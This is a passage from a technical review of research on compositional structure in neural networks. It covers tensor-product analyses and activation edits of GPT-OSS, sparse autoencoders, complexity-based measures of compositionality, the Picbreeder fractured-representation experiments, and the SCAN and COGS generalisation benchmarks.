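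This experiment shows that the structure is there, but not that the language model uses it, because the decoder was a new network. The next experiment tested GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what a short program returns, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the whole problem, at all 25 layers, with tensor products that imitated them, and then had GPT-OSS write its answer. On every task, its average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy, which was 0.76 on syllogisms and at least 0.94 on the other five.

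The best roles here were specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list that x stands for". The imitations also worked best when each word's vector encoded both that word and the earlier ones.

### Editing the parts

If a vector is a sum of separate parts, one can take out a part and put in another. To make a network that has read Q M Z behave as if it had read Q M U, one computes

E − W(f_Z ⊗ r₃) + W(f_U ⊗ r₃),

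where E is the network's own vector, r₃ is the role for third place, and the two terms with W come from the DISCOVER model. The edit changes every number in the vector, so it does not assume that the third letter has its own units. In the letter networks that pack a list into one vector, such edits almost always had the intended effect.

Editing GPT-OSS takes more work because each word also affects the vectors of later words. To turn "spy" into "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", McCoy and colleagues had to change the vectors for "spy" and for everything after it, at every layer. They tried 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each, and the mean success rate was 0.903. The table gives some of the results.

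| Edit to GPT-OSS's vectors | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in a sum | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 0.978 |
| Replace a letter in a program's list | 0.99 |
| Change which function a program calls | 0.95 |
| Change which variable the program gives to the function | 0.96 |
| Move a letter from one variable's list to another's | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
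| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |

Edits that move something inside the network give the most direct evidence about binding, because they change how the words are arranged but not the words themselves. After one such edit, GPT-OSS treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were polite. Martin and Doumas had required that a structured system be able to rearrange elements in this way without changing them.

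McCoy and colleagues tested whether these edits change a word's grammatical role or only its position, using pairs of edits that make the same shift in position but different grammatical changes. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" from fifth place to eighth takes it from a phrase that modifies the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same shift takes it from the object to a phrase that modifies the object. If only position mattered, an edit calculated for one sentence would work on the other.

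Edits that matched the sentence worked at least 94% of the time. Mismatched edits worked at most 7% of the time in sentences with prepositional phrases, like the two above, but in sentences with relative clauses, some worked up to 61% of the time. So the edits act on grammatical structure, but in some sentences their effect also seems to depend on word position.

### Reusable parts or a list of pairs

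A network could pass all these tests without any reusable parts. It might have one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object", and add the vectors for whichever pairs of word and role occur. McCoy and colleagues built a network like this, with a random vector for each pair of letter and position. DISCOVER imitated it well.

DISCOVER can do this because its model is sometimes too flexible. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, every pair can have a cell of its own in the table of products, and the linear layer can then turn each cell into any vector whatever. To discourage this, McCoy and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

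L = MSE + λ‖F‖₂,₁ + λ‖R‖₂,₁.

MSE is the mean squared difference from the network's vectors, F and R are the tables of filler and role vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each row of a table holds the values of all its vectors in one dimension. The penalty adds up the lengths of the rows, so training tends to leave some dimensions at zero, and the pairs then have to share the remaining dimensions.

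They also withheld some letter-position pairs from DISCOVER's training. For example, it might never see C in third place, but it would see C in other places and other letters in third place. DISCOVER can work out the missing vector if the network combines letters and positions by a regular method, but not if every pair has an arbitrary vector.

Suppose DISCOVER gets everything else right and matches the withheld pairs at random. If *n* pairs are withheld, *n* letters and *n* places remain, and the chance of matching them all correctly is 1/*n*!. That is 1/2 for two pairs, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four. A single pair is certain to be matched correctly, so the test is informative only with two or more.

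DISCOVER clearly beat this baseline for almost all the networks when several pairs were new. It did so for the middle-layer vectors of the full stop in all seven language models and for five of the six tasks in GPT-OSS. The exceptions were arithmetic in GPT-OSS and the ordinary transformer trained to interleave letters. On the arithmetic problems that McCoy and colleagues used to choose λ, DISCOVER scored 0.43 with two new pairs, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

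A failure on this test is weaker evidence than a success, because noise in the vectors can also cause a failure. GPT-OSS may store numbers in arithmetic problems less regularly than it stores words, or DISCOVER may have missed a regularity.

In the three models on which the penalty was tuned, it raised scores for the full stop's vectors with several new pairs from 0.00 to between 0.86 and 0.90. The penalty does not seem to have created the structure, because when the same procedure was applied to the network with random vectors, DISCOVER failed completely on new pairs. It succeeded on a network built with a real tensor product.

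These results contradict the premise that trained networks have no reusable parts, at least for the networks and tasks studied. The pattern for a part recurs across contexts, DISCOVER can predict it for pairs left out of its training, and changing the pattern usually changes the output as expected. However, the networks themselves were trained on those pairs, so the test does not show that a network can handle combinations absent from its training, and many networks cannot.

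### Limits of the evidence

The researchers chose the roles themselves, and a good score does not prove that the network uses the same ones. A network that counts positions only from the left would also get a high score with bidirectional roles, because those include positions from the left as well as from the right. A 2020 version of the method let the model find its own roles, but the 2026 study did not use it. DISCOVER also cannot show which binding method a network uses. It can imitate holographic reduced representations and the other main schemes, because they are all special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear layer.

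The tasks were also unusually regular, since a short program could do each of them perfectly and the sentences came from templates. Most ordinary language mixes regular structure with idioms, vague categories and statistical patterns, and the study did not test whether a tensor product would describe a model's vectors for such language.

Even on these tasks the fit was only approximate. The decoder correctly reconstructed 71% of complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's middle-layer vectors and 96% from DISCOVER's imitations of those vectors, although it had trained only on the real ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors are a noisy version of the structure and the imitations a clean one. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that DISCOVER is given the words and their positions, while GPT-OSS's vectors may have lost some of them. Under either explanation, a high score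 for the imitations can overstate how much information the real vectors contain.

Zhang and McCoy directly measured how well tensor products fit the vectors in another set of models. For simple sentences, tensor products accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the vectors of models built to represent whole sentences. For language models they accounted for at least 60%, so they may have left up to 40% unexplained.

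McCoy and colleagues see support here for Smolensky's view that symbolic rules describe networks only approximately, a position they call limitivism. It falls between the two options in Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, because the networks have constituents but do not simply implement a symbol system. It is still unclear whether the departures from symbolic rules are noise or are useful, perhaps for handling the less regular parts of language.

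### Linear representations

Much work on the insides of language models assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Zhang and McCoy write it as

h = Σᵢ cᵢ,

where h is the network's vector and each cᵢ is the vector for one concept. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors. In 2013, researchers found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

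In its simplest form, the linear hypothesis describes the plain sum that loses order, so 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would get the same vector. Making each concept a pair, such as "1 in second place", avoids the problem. A tensor product representation is then a special case of the hypothesis, because it is also a sum with one term for each pair. The linear hypothesis allows the vectors for "1 in second place" and "1 in third place" to be unrelated, whereas a tensor product builds both from the same vector for 1.

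Zhang and McCoy show that several standard findings follow from this stricter version. If a network's vector is a tensor product passed through a linear layer, changing the second number of 2, 1, 7 from 1 to 5 changes the vector by

W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂).

The first and third numbers cancel out, so changing the second number from 1 to 5 should add the same vector in 2, 1, 7 as in 3, 1, 0. The network's vector for 2, 5, 7 should therefore equal the one for 2, 1, 7, minus the one for 3, 1, 0, plus the one for 3, 5, 0. In the recurrent networks, the result of this kind of sum was closest to the correct list's vector 99.2% of the time.

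A tensor product model also implies that linear probes should work, because unbinding a role is a linear operation. Zhang and McCoy calculated the weights of a probe for each role from one fitted tensor product model, without training the probes. The calculated probes largely matched the accuracy of trained ones and did badly at the same positions in the recurrent networks. All the calculated probes for a network used the same filler vectors, so the subject and object probes may be detecting the same code for "actor" in two different roles.

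In activation patching, another common technique, researchers copy a vector from a model's run on one sentence into its run on another and observe how the output changes. Zhang and McCoy replaced the copied vector with one they had calculated from a tensor product. In three language models, the effects of the real and calculated patches correlated at 0.9998 or higher.

Analogies and patches would work equally well if a network had an arbitrary vector for each pair, because the unchanged pairs would still cancel. They confirm that the vectors are sums, but tests with withheld pairs are needed to show that the terms of those sums share parts. Zhang and McCoy ran an exploratory test of this kind, and their tensor product models also handled the withheld pairs.

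### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find the concepts in a larger network's vectors without being told what they are. It computes

a = σ(W₁h + b₁)

and then reconstructs h as a weighted sum of learned vectors, called features, with the entries of a as the weights. The function σ makes most of the weights zero, so each reconstruction uses only a few features from a long list. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and strengthening it made the model fixate on the bridge.

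Unlike DISCOVER, the method doesn't require anyone to propose a structure first. But someone has to work out afterwards what the features mean, and McCoy and colleagues say these are usually only partly interpretable. Zhang and McCoy note that researchers still disagree about how useful the method is.

Their own experiment illustrates one difficulty, which is that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a vector well from features that are not the parts a researcher would want to find. They trained autoencoders on vectors from six models for sentences in which they knew the subject, verb and object. The reconstructions accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. To check whether each pair of word and role, such as "actor as subject", had a matching feature, they measured how often a feature was more active on sentences with the pair than on sentences without it. An unrelated feature would score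 about 50%. The average was 97.9% for GPT-OSS but only 72.5% for ModernBERT, a model that represents sentences. When the training also rewarded features for matching the known pairs, ModernBERT's score rose to 99.99%, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

Even an ideal set of features would leave out the relations between them. The sentences used 77 nouns, each of which could be subject or object, and five verbs, so a complete list has 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 features. Nothing in the list connects "actor as subject" with "actor as object". A tensor product makes that connection explicit and needs only 82 word vectors and three role vectors. The difference is modest here, but with a thousand nouns and twenty roles, the list would need 20,000 features and the tensor product 1,020 vectors. Someone who searched a network only for separate features could find all of them and still wrongly conclude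 that the network does not reuse its parts.

### Variables and abstract rules

Computer programs are a demanding test of binding because the names in them are arbitrary. Nothing about the letter x suggests the list S, M, V, so a model has to get the connection from the program itself. In the programs that GPT-OSS read, two functions and two lists had interchangeable names and could appear in either order. The last line applied one function to one list, so the model had to track which list belonged to which variable to answer correctly.

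This information can be edited precisely. When McCoy and colleagues edited GPT-OSS's vectors to change the variable in the last line or move a letter from one list to the other, the model usually gave the right answer for the altered program. They also tried editing only the vectors of the item they wanted to change, leaving its traces in later vectors unchanged. Across the tasks, this worked almost as well as the full edit for replacing an item but much less well for moving one. So a word's identity seems to be stored mostly in its own vectors, while information about its place in the structure is spread over many others.

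DISCOVER describes the vectors that result from binding but does not explain how a network produces them. Ordinary networks contain no step that computes a tensor product. To find the mechanism, Feng and Steinhardt (2024) and Gur-Arieh and others (2026) studied how language models track which properties belong to which entities in a text, and Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied how transformers learn to bind variables in programs. Yang and others (2025) argued that language models develop symbolic mechanisms that support abstract reasoning. Such mechanisms would matter to the critics' argument because a rule stated over variables applies to whatever values they take. The encodings in GPT-OSS are compatible with such rules but do not show that the model has them, since a network could process a regular code in an irregular way.

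### Measuring compositionality by compression

DISCOVER can test a proposed structure, but it does not measure how compositional a representation is overall. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) defines such a measure using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. Something with a simple pattern has low complexity even if it is large.

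Let Z be a table of a network's vectors, one for each of many inputs. The shortest program that outputs Z may work by describing every vector with a "sentence", which is a string of symbols, and then applying a rule that turns sentences into vectors. If W is the list of sentences, the compositionality of Z is

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W) = [K(p) + K(W|p) + K(f) + K(Z|W, f)] / [K(f) + K(Z|W, f)].

K(p) is the length of the code that specifies the language, meaning how probable each sentence is, and K(W|p) is the length of the code for the sentences themselves. K(f) is the length of the rule, and K(Z|W, f) is the length of the corrections to its errors. The language is whichever one makes the whole program shortest, so it need not be one that people speak. The score is 1 + (K(p) + K(W|p)) / (K(f) + K(Z|W, f)), so it is high when the sentences carry a lot of information and a simple rule turns them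 into vectors.

For example, suppose we draw a million objects at random from the earlier world of coloured objects, which has five properties with ten values each. Naming one of 100,000 possibilities takes log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so the sentences take 16.6 million bits. We can ignore the bits needed to describe the language and assume that the rule makes no errors. If every possible object has an unrelated vector of 1,000 bits, the rule is a table of 100,000 vectors and takes 100 million bits. The score is 1 + 16.6/100, or about 1.17. If each vector instead consists of five blocks of 200 bits, one for each property, the rule needs only 50 blocks, or 10,000 bits, and the score is about 1,660.

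Scores in other cases are also as expected. A vector that never changes gets a low score because there is nothing to describe. Vectors that vary smoothly score low because strings of symbols describe them badly and need long corrections. Elmoznino and colleagues also made artificial data with known rules, for which they could calculate the description lengths. Scores fell when the meaning of a word depended more on its neighbours and when the grammar had more rules. They rose with sentence length when vector size was held fixed. An older measure, which checks whether similar sentences have similar vectors, fell as sentences got longer, when it should have risen.

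No procedure can find the shortest program for every dataset, so the calculation is impossible in general for real data. Elmoznino and colleagues instead estimated a simpler version, in which the researcher supplies the sentences. They trained a network to predict each vector from its sentence, added the vectors to its training data a few at a time, and totaled the bits needed to correct its errors at each step. A network learns a simple rule quickly, so it makes few errors and the total is low.

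They applied this to a game in which one artificial agent describes objects to another in a language the two develop during training. With ordinary training the score was 1, the minimum, so the agents were using arbitrary names. The score was higher when the researchers periodically reset the agents and taught the new ones from their predecessors' sentences, which favours languages that are easy to learn. The researchers also compared image captions in English, French, Spanish, German and Japanese and found similar scores, with Japanese slightly higher. That comparison assumed that all five languages are equally expressive, relied on machine translations from English, and used a sentence-embedding model's outputs to represent the captions' meanings.

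Elmoznino and colleagues did not estimate the full measure, in which the program must find its own sentences, for any trained network. They suggest training another network to invent the sentences, but warn that the result could depend on that network's design and on how much data it receives. The score also depends on sample size. The block code above would score about 3,320 with two million objects instead of one million, even though the code is the same. A fair comparison between two networks would therefore need samples of the same size and a good way of finding the sentences.

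## Networks that give the right output from disorganised parts

McCoy and colleagues found reusable parts in networks that did their tasks well, but a network can also do well without such parts. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that networks trained in the usual way tend to reach the right output through duplicated and overlapping mechanisms. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis.

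A representation is fractured if the network uses several disconnected mechanisms for one concept when one would be enough. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other, for example when changing a person's hair colour in an image generator also changes the leaves in the background. Kumar and colleagues call the ideal case a unified factored representation, in which each regularity has one mechanism and independent properties stay separate.

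The function y = |x|, an example that Lehman and Stanley (2026) use in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, makes the difference concrete. Here are two ways to compute it:

f(x) = k(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), with k = 1

g(x) = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x), with a = b = 1

The two networks give the same output for every x, but f stores the slope once, while g stores it twice, so g is fractured. Suppose both are then trained on new data to output 2 at x = 1. In f, training changes k to 2, which makes both sides of the graph steeper. In g, it changes only a, so the output at x = −1 is still 1. Nobody could have predicted this difference by testing the original networks' outputs.

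### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would produce the next generation. A small neural network drew each picture pixel by pixel, taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre as inputs and producing its hue, saturation and brightness. Researchers can draw the activity of any hidden unit in the same way, so they can see everything the network computes. They can't do this for a language model because it has too many possible inputs.

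Picbreeder users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose which to breed from. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then combined the networks that generated the chosen pictures and changed them at random, sometimes adding units or connections. Users had no set target and often continued from pictures that strangers had published, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained a second network of the same layered design, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, the standard training method. After 100,000 steps it drew what looked like the same skull.

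The networks have little in common internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units represent the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. It contains only 24 distinct patterns, because many units just pass a pattern on to the next layer. The trained network has many more patterns, mostly irregular patchworks of fine detail, and left-right symmetry appears only in the output layer.

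The bred network's ancestors began producing symmetric images by chance, long before the images looked like skulls, and later changes built on that symmetry. A unit is symmetric if it gives the same value at x and −x, and any unit whose inputs are all symmetric is symmetric too.

Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights in each network. In the bred network, varying one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and varying another made it wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. Networks that drew a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the bred apple network swung the stem from side to side, while a weight in the trained one that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

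### The predicted harm

Kumar and colleagues expect fracture and entanglement to harm generalisation, creativity and learning. They expect generalisation to suffer most at the frontiers of knowledge, where data is scarce and a network has to apply principles it learned elsewhere. It cannot do so if each piece of a principle covers only a narrow range of cases. Creativity would suffer because inventing a new face, for example, means changing some properties while preserving others, which entanglement makes difficult. Learning would suffer because an improvement to one copy of a skill does not reach the other copies. If a model had one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, a better method learned in calculus would not help with physics.

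The picture experiments support only part of this. They show that most small changes to the trained networks' weights spoil the picture, which bears on creativity if changing weights is a fair stand-in for imagining variations. They don't test generalisation, because the networks were trained on every pixel of the picture. Extending the results to language models relies on an analogy in which one picture stands for everything a model can do.

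Lehman and Stanley, two of the original paper's four authors, have since tested the prediction about learning. They studied catastrophic forgetting, in which networks lose old knowledge as they train on new data. They repeatedly trained networks towards a variation of the original pattern and back, using only part of the input range, such as the right half of y = |x|. Then they checked whether the networks still gave the right output on the rest. Factored networks forgot substantially less than ordinary ones, both on functions like this and on pictures. Training new networks to imitate the factored representations also reduced forgetting.

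The advantage depends on the new data being compatible with the network's structure. Asymmetric data can break a symmetric representation, and so can a compatible change that is too large, such as a jump to a very different slope. The data also don't determine which structure is right. Between −1 and 1, y = |x| is also part of a repeating triangle wave. A network organised around the wave would be just as unified as one organised around the absolute value, but it would give different answers outside that interval.

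### Evidence from language models

Kumar and colleagues' first example from language models is GPT-3, released in 2020. They told it they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers and asked how many things they had. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials, but was wrong all three times when the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They concluded that it used different procedures for different objects. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake.

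They found similar contrasts in the early 2025 version of GPT-4o. It could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh items in a list of numbers, but failed when the list contained words. Its image generator could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's.

These contrasts rest on only a few trials each, so they are suggestive at best, and they could arise without duplicate mechanisms. A model with a single adding mechanism would also get the wrong total for the animals if it misread one of the numbers. The word task was also harder than the number task because its list was the sentence "I am coming for tomorrow that way". Replacing "I" with "You" makes "am" ungrammatical, and GPT-4o changed that word too, against instructions.

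Correct answers are equally inconclusive, because GPT-4 may have learned one general method of addition or just enough special cases to cover the questions people asked. Kumar and colleagues accept both possibilities, which makes their hypothesis hard to refute by testing what models can do. The evidence therefore has to come from examining the models' internals.

Some of that evidence favours them. They cite Nikankin and others (2024), who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, some of which apply only to numbers in a certain range. They also cite Lindsey and others (2025), who found that one of Anthropic's Claude models added 36 and 59 partly with the rule that "around 40 + around 50 is around 92". Researchers found that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many local rules, one of which applied only when a player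 had just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied.

These results are evidence that models do not use a single textbook algorithm for addition, but they do not establish that models have separate adders for separate subjects. A model could use the same set of rough rules for pencils, chickens and calculus. To demonstrate fracture, researchers would have to show, for example, that disabling the steps a model uses to add pencils leaves its ability to add chickens intact. The DISCOVER tests were also inconclusive for arithmetic.

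In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) describe the later evidence as contradictory. Several groups have found that language models represent counting, days of the week and colours with simple, regular geometric shapes. However, Dong and others (2026) found that GPT-5 became 18.3% worse at following instructions when they changed a prompt's wording but not its meaning. Sensitivity to wording can have many causes, so this is weaker evidence about representations than the shapes are. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have well-organised representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones elsewhere. If so, a single verdict on language models would be misleading.

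### Objections to the picture comparison

A change of axes can make an orderly code look like noise, as in the earlier example of the coloured objects, so the trained skull network might look orderly along the right axes. Kumar and colleagues tested this by redrawing its activity along its principal components, the directions in which the activity varies most. The patterns looked slightly more organised, but still far less so than the bred network's. They also changed groups of weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. The trained skull again became distorted, while the bred one stayed symmetric.

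A change of axes cannot make an asymmetric layer fully symmetric, because any weighted sum of symmetric units is itself symmetric. It could still reveal a symmetric part that the later layers use, alongside irregular patterns that they cancel out. Kumar and colleagues saw something like this when they repeated the experiment with networks that used only ReLU units. Many hidden units showed a recognisable skull covered in irregular detail, which cancelled out by the end. They count this as further evidence of fracture, but it may also mean that the trained networks contain more usable structure than they appear to. Fitting a proposed structure to the activity, as DISCOVER does, would be a better way to find out.

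The scale of the experiment is a bigger problem. Each network learned a single picture, so it had no examples showing that skulls in general are symmetric or that mouths can open. A language model is trained on the same word in many sentences, so a single representation of that word is more useful to it. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a network learned two, eight or trillions of skulls, but leave the answer to future work. McCoy and colleagues' results suggest that varied data can lead to shared parts, at least for words and grammatical roles.

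Another possible objection is that the trained network inherited an unsuitable design. Its layers and unusual mix of units came from the bred network, whose sparse wiring had evolved together with its weights. The ReLU experiment addresses the objection about the units. As for the wiring, Kumar and colleagues tried gradient descent on the original sparse network, and all three attempts failed to reproduce the skull.

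Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, had more success. They kept the sparse wiring, reset the other weights and retrained the network, and many of its hidden patterns were then symmetric. They also started with a densely connected network and repeatedly removed units that closely duplicated others in the same layer, retraining each time. This reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns.

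To score the networks, Do and colleagues changed each remaining weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored 0 on every picture, even when they had as many weights left as networks pruned by removing duplicates, which always scored above 0. Scores also peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture. The measure is imperfect because a weight that barely affects the picture passes as easily as one that opens the skull's mouth. The results still indicate that wiring and depth influence how organised a trained network becomes.

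Kumar and colleagues say that they chose weight changes that showed both networks in their best light while still being representative, and they published the full set, which largely answers the worry about cherry-picked weights. But Picbreeder's users also saw the results of random changes to a network's weights and bred from the pictures they liked, so networks that responded gracefully to such changes were more likely to have descendants. Varying the weights therefore tests the bred network on something its breeding had favoured, whereas the trained network only had to match the picture. The difference between the two networks is real, but it may reflect what each process rewarded more than how each searched.

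### Rewarding regular representations

Sheppard and colleagues tested whether gradient descent would produce more orderly networks if the training rewarded order. They add a second network, called a unified factored organizer, which tries to compress the main network's activity and then reconstruct it. Everything has to pass through a very narrow layer, sometimes only two numbers wide, so simple patterns come out well and irregular ones do not. The main network is trained to minimise

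L = L_task + λ(t)·L_aux,

where L_task is its error on the task, L_aux is the organizer's mean squared reconstruction error, and λ(t) sets the importance of the second term at step t. It starts at zero so that the main network can begin learning the task first.

The main network could make its activity easy to reconstruct simply by shrinking it all towards zero. Sheppard and colleagues prevent this by rescaling each unit's activity to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The organizer could also undermine the method by learning to reconstruct irregular patterns, so it trains only on the share of activity it already reconstructs best, which falls to 10% in the later experiments.

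The organizer can use either one unit's activity across many inputs or a whole layer's activity on one input. Both versions produced butterfly networks with more symmetric hidden patterns than ordinary training did. But the results varied with the random starting weights, and even the successful networks reproduced the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The single-unit version also produced many redundant units. Redundancy is part of what Kumar and colleagues mean by fracture, so patterns that are easy to compress are not necessarily unified.

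For a numerical test, Sheppard and colleagues used grokking, in which a network first fits its training data and only much later, often suddenly, starts answering new problems correctly. The task was division modulo 97, where x/y = z means that yz and x leave the same remainder when divided by 97. For example, 1/2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible problems and recorded when it first got at least 99% of the other half right.

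They ran each setup eight times, with and without weight decay, a common technique that steadily pulls weights towards zero. The table gives the median number of training steps, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| What the organizer looked at | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| No organizer | 98,000 (8) | 1,255,000 (8) |
| Single attention weights across problems | 8,000 (8) | 11,000 (6) |
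| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 (8) | 16,000 (8) |
| A layer's units on one problem | 31,000 (8) | 66,000 (8) |
| Single units across problems | 48,000 (7) | no median (1) |

The best setup was about 12 times faster than weight decay alone and, without weight decay, about 114 times faster than ordinary training. These figures include only the main network's training steps, not the computation needed to run the organizer. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the organizer by trial and error but used a single weight-decay setting, 0.03. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that varying weight decay from 0.3 to 3 in one-layer transformers strongly affected when grokking happened. A better-tuned baseline might therefore narrow the gap.

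The control experiments suggest that part of the benefit comes from compressing the activity. When applied to a layer's attention weights, an untrained organizer with random weights cut the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000, and a trained one cut it to 13,000. But the untrained organizer was harmful when applied to single attention weights, and only one run in eight succeeded within 150,000 steps.

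### Whether gradient descent is to blame

Gradient descent trained every network in these experiments, including the ones with orderly patterns. It also solved the division task without an organizer or weight decay in all eight runs, although that took over a million steps. *Progress measures for grokking* reported no grokking without weight decay in a typical run, but on a different network. So gradient descent can find general solutions, and the solution it finds depends heavily on what the training rewards and how long the training lasts.

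Kumar and colleagues blame only "conventional" gradient descent, which trains a network of fixed design towards a single target. They cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which the evolutionary algorithm NEAT was given Picbreeder images as targets to reproduce. It found networks with many more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that evolution can produce disorganised networks too. Sheppard and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, because many different networks fit the same data and an ordinary measure of error does not score the well-organised ones any better.

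The grokking results are weaker evidence about fracture. Sheppard and colleagues measured how soon the transformers generalised and how compressible their activity was, but not whether each regularity had a single mechanism. The test was also fairly easy by Hadley's standards, because each number appeared about 48 times in each position during training and only the pairings were new. The fastest version of the organizer also needs a fixed place for every possible input, which is feasible for 9,312 division problems but not for language.

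## Benchmarks that withhold combinations

The division task in the grokking experiments withheld pairs of numbers at random. Harder tests of compositional generalisation withhold combinations by design. The researchers include every part and every rule in the training data, then test the network on combinations it has never met. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the design as three conditions:

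P_test ⊆ P_train, R_test ⊆ R_train, C_test ∩ C_train = ∅.

P is the set of parts, R the set of rules for combining them, and C the set of combinations. The first two conditions keep the test fair, and the third prevents a model from passing by memory alone. Scores depend heavily on how different the new combinations are from those in training, which the conditions do not specify.

### SCAN

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built a language of 13 words whose commands translate into sequences drawn from six possible actions. In the command "jump around left after jump twice", "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump around left" means turning left and jumping, four times over. "After" means the second half is carried out first, so the answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP. The grammar generates 20,910 commands.

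Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks in 180 configurations. When they picked the training commands at random, the task was easy. The best configuration got 99.8% of new commands right after training on 80% of the language, and one network still got about 93% right after training on 4%. Other ways of dividing the data, called splits, gave very different results:

- In the "jump" split, the network sees "jump" only as a command on its own, along with every command that uses "walk", "run" and "look". The test consists of commands such as "jump twice". The best score was 1.2%.
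- The "turn left" split does the same with "turn left". The best score was 90.3%.
- In the length split, the network trains on commands that need up to 22 actions and is tested on those that need 24 to 48. "Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" needs 16 + 9 = 25. The best score was 20.8%.

"Turn left" was easier because its action, LTURN, also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the networks were trained on examples that combine it with other actions. JUMP appeared only by itself. The networks' vectors reflected this difference. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at a right angle, was 0.73 between "run" and "look" but only 0.15 between "jump" and its closest command.

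One could object that the training data never show that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk", and Lake and Baroni accept that this may be too hard for a network to infer. SCAN does contain commands of another kind, such as "turn left", which can take "twice" but not "around right". A network that can't tell which kind "jump" is has an excuse for mistakes on "jump around right", but not on "jump twice", which means the same thing either way.

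Lake and Baroni also tried adding composed "jump" commands to the training data. The score rose to 38.3% with 8 commands and to 88.4% with 32. Someone who had grasped the rule for "twice" would not need 32 examples of jumping. Even the successful "turn left" network made odd mistakes, such as failing to carry out "jump right and turn left" when it could carry out "jump right and turn left twice".

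The networks did poorly on longer sequences partly because they stopped too soon. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. But accuracy still fell from about 96% for 24 actions to 23% for 48.

A later split withholds every command that combines "around" with "right". *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) reports that convolutional networks, which process a sequence through overlapping windows, did much better than recurrent ones on this split and on "jump". But the convolutional networks' errors were unsystematic too, so they had not fully learned any of the rules.

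### Familiar words in new positions

SCAN covers very little of English grammar. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a larger fragment and asked networks to translate sentences into logical formulas. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄).

The subscripts give each word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, and the asterisk marks "the". In the formula, the hedgehog is the agent of the eating at position 2, and the cake is the thing eaten.

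The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps. "Hedgehog" appears there only as a subject, but the test set also uses it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". This is close to a test of Hadley's strong systematicity, especially because some test sentences put the word inside an embedded clause. The test set covers 21 kinds of gap, with 1,000 sentences for each.

Eighteen of the cases are lexical, meaning that a known word appears in a known structure where it has not appeared before. Three are structural, meaning that the structure itself is new. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training but appear as subjects in the test. The other two test clauses or prepositional phrases nested 3 to 12 levels deep, while the training examples have at most 2 levels.

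Kim and Linzen trained small networks from scratch, and these scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences. On the withheld combinations, transformers averaged 35%, and two kinds of recurrent network averaged 32% and 16%. The standard deviation across random seeds was 6 to 8 percentage points. Almost all the successes were on lexical cases, and the networks scored at or near zero on structural ones. A transformer five times larger did no better. Giving the networks 100 examples of each withheld word instead of one helped, but only with the lexical cases.

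### Making the compounds differ

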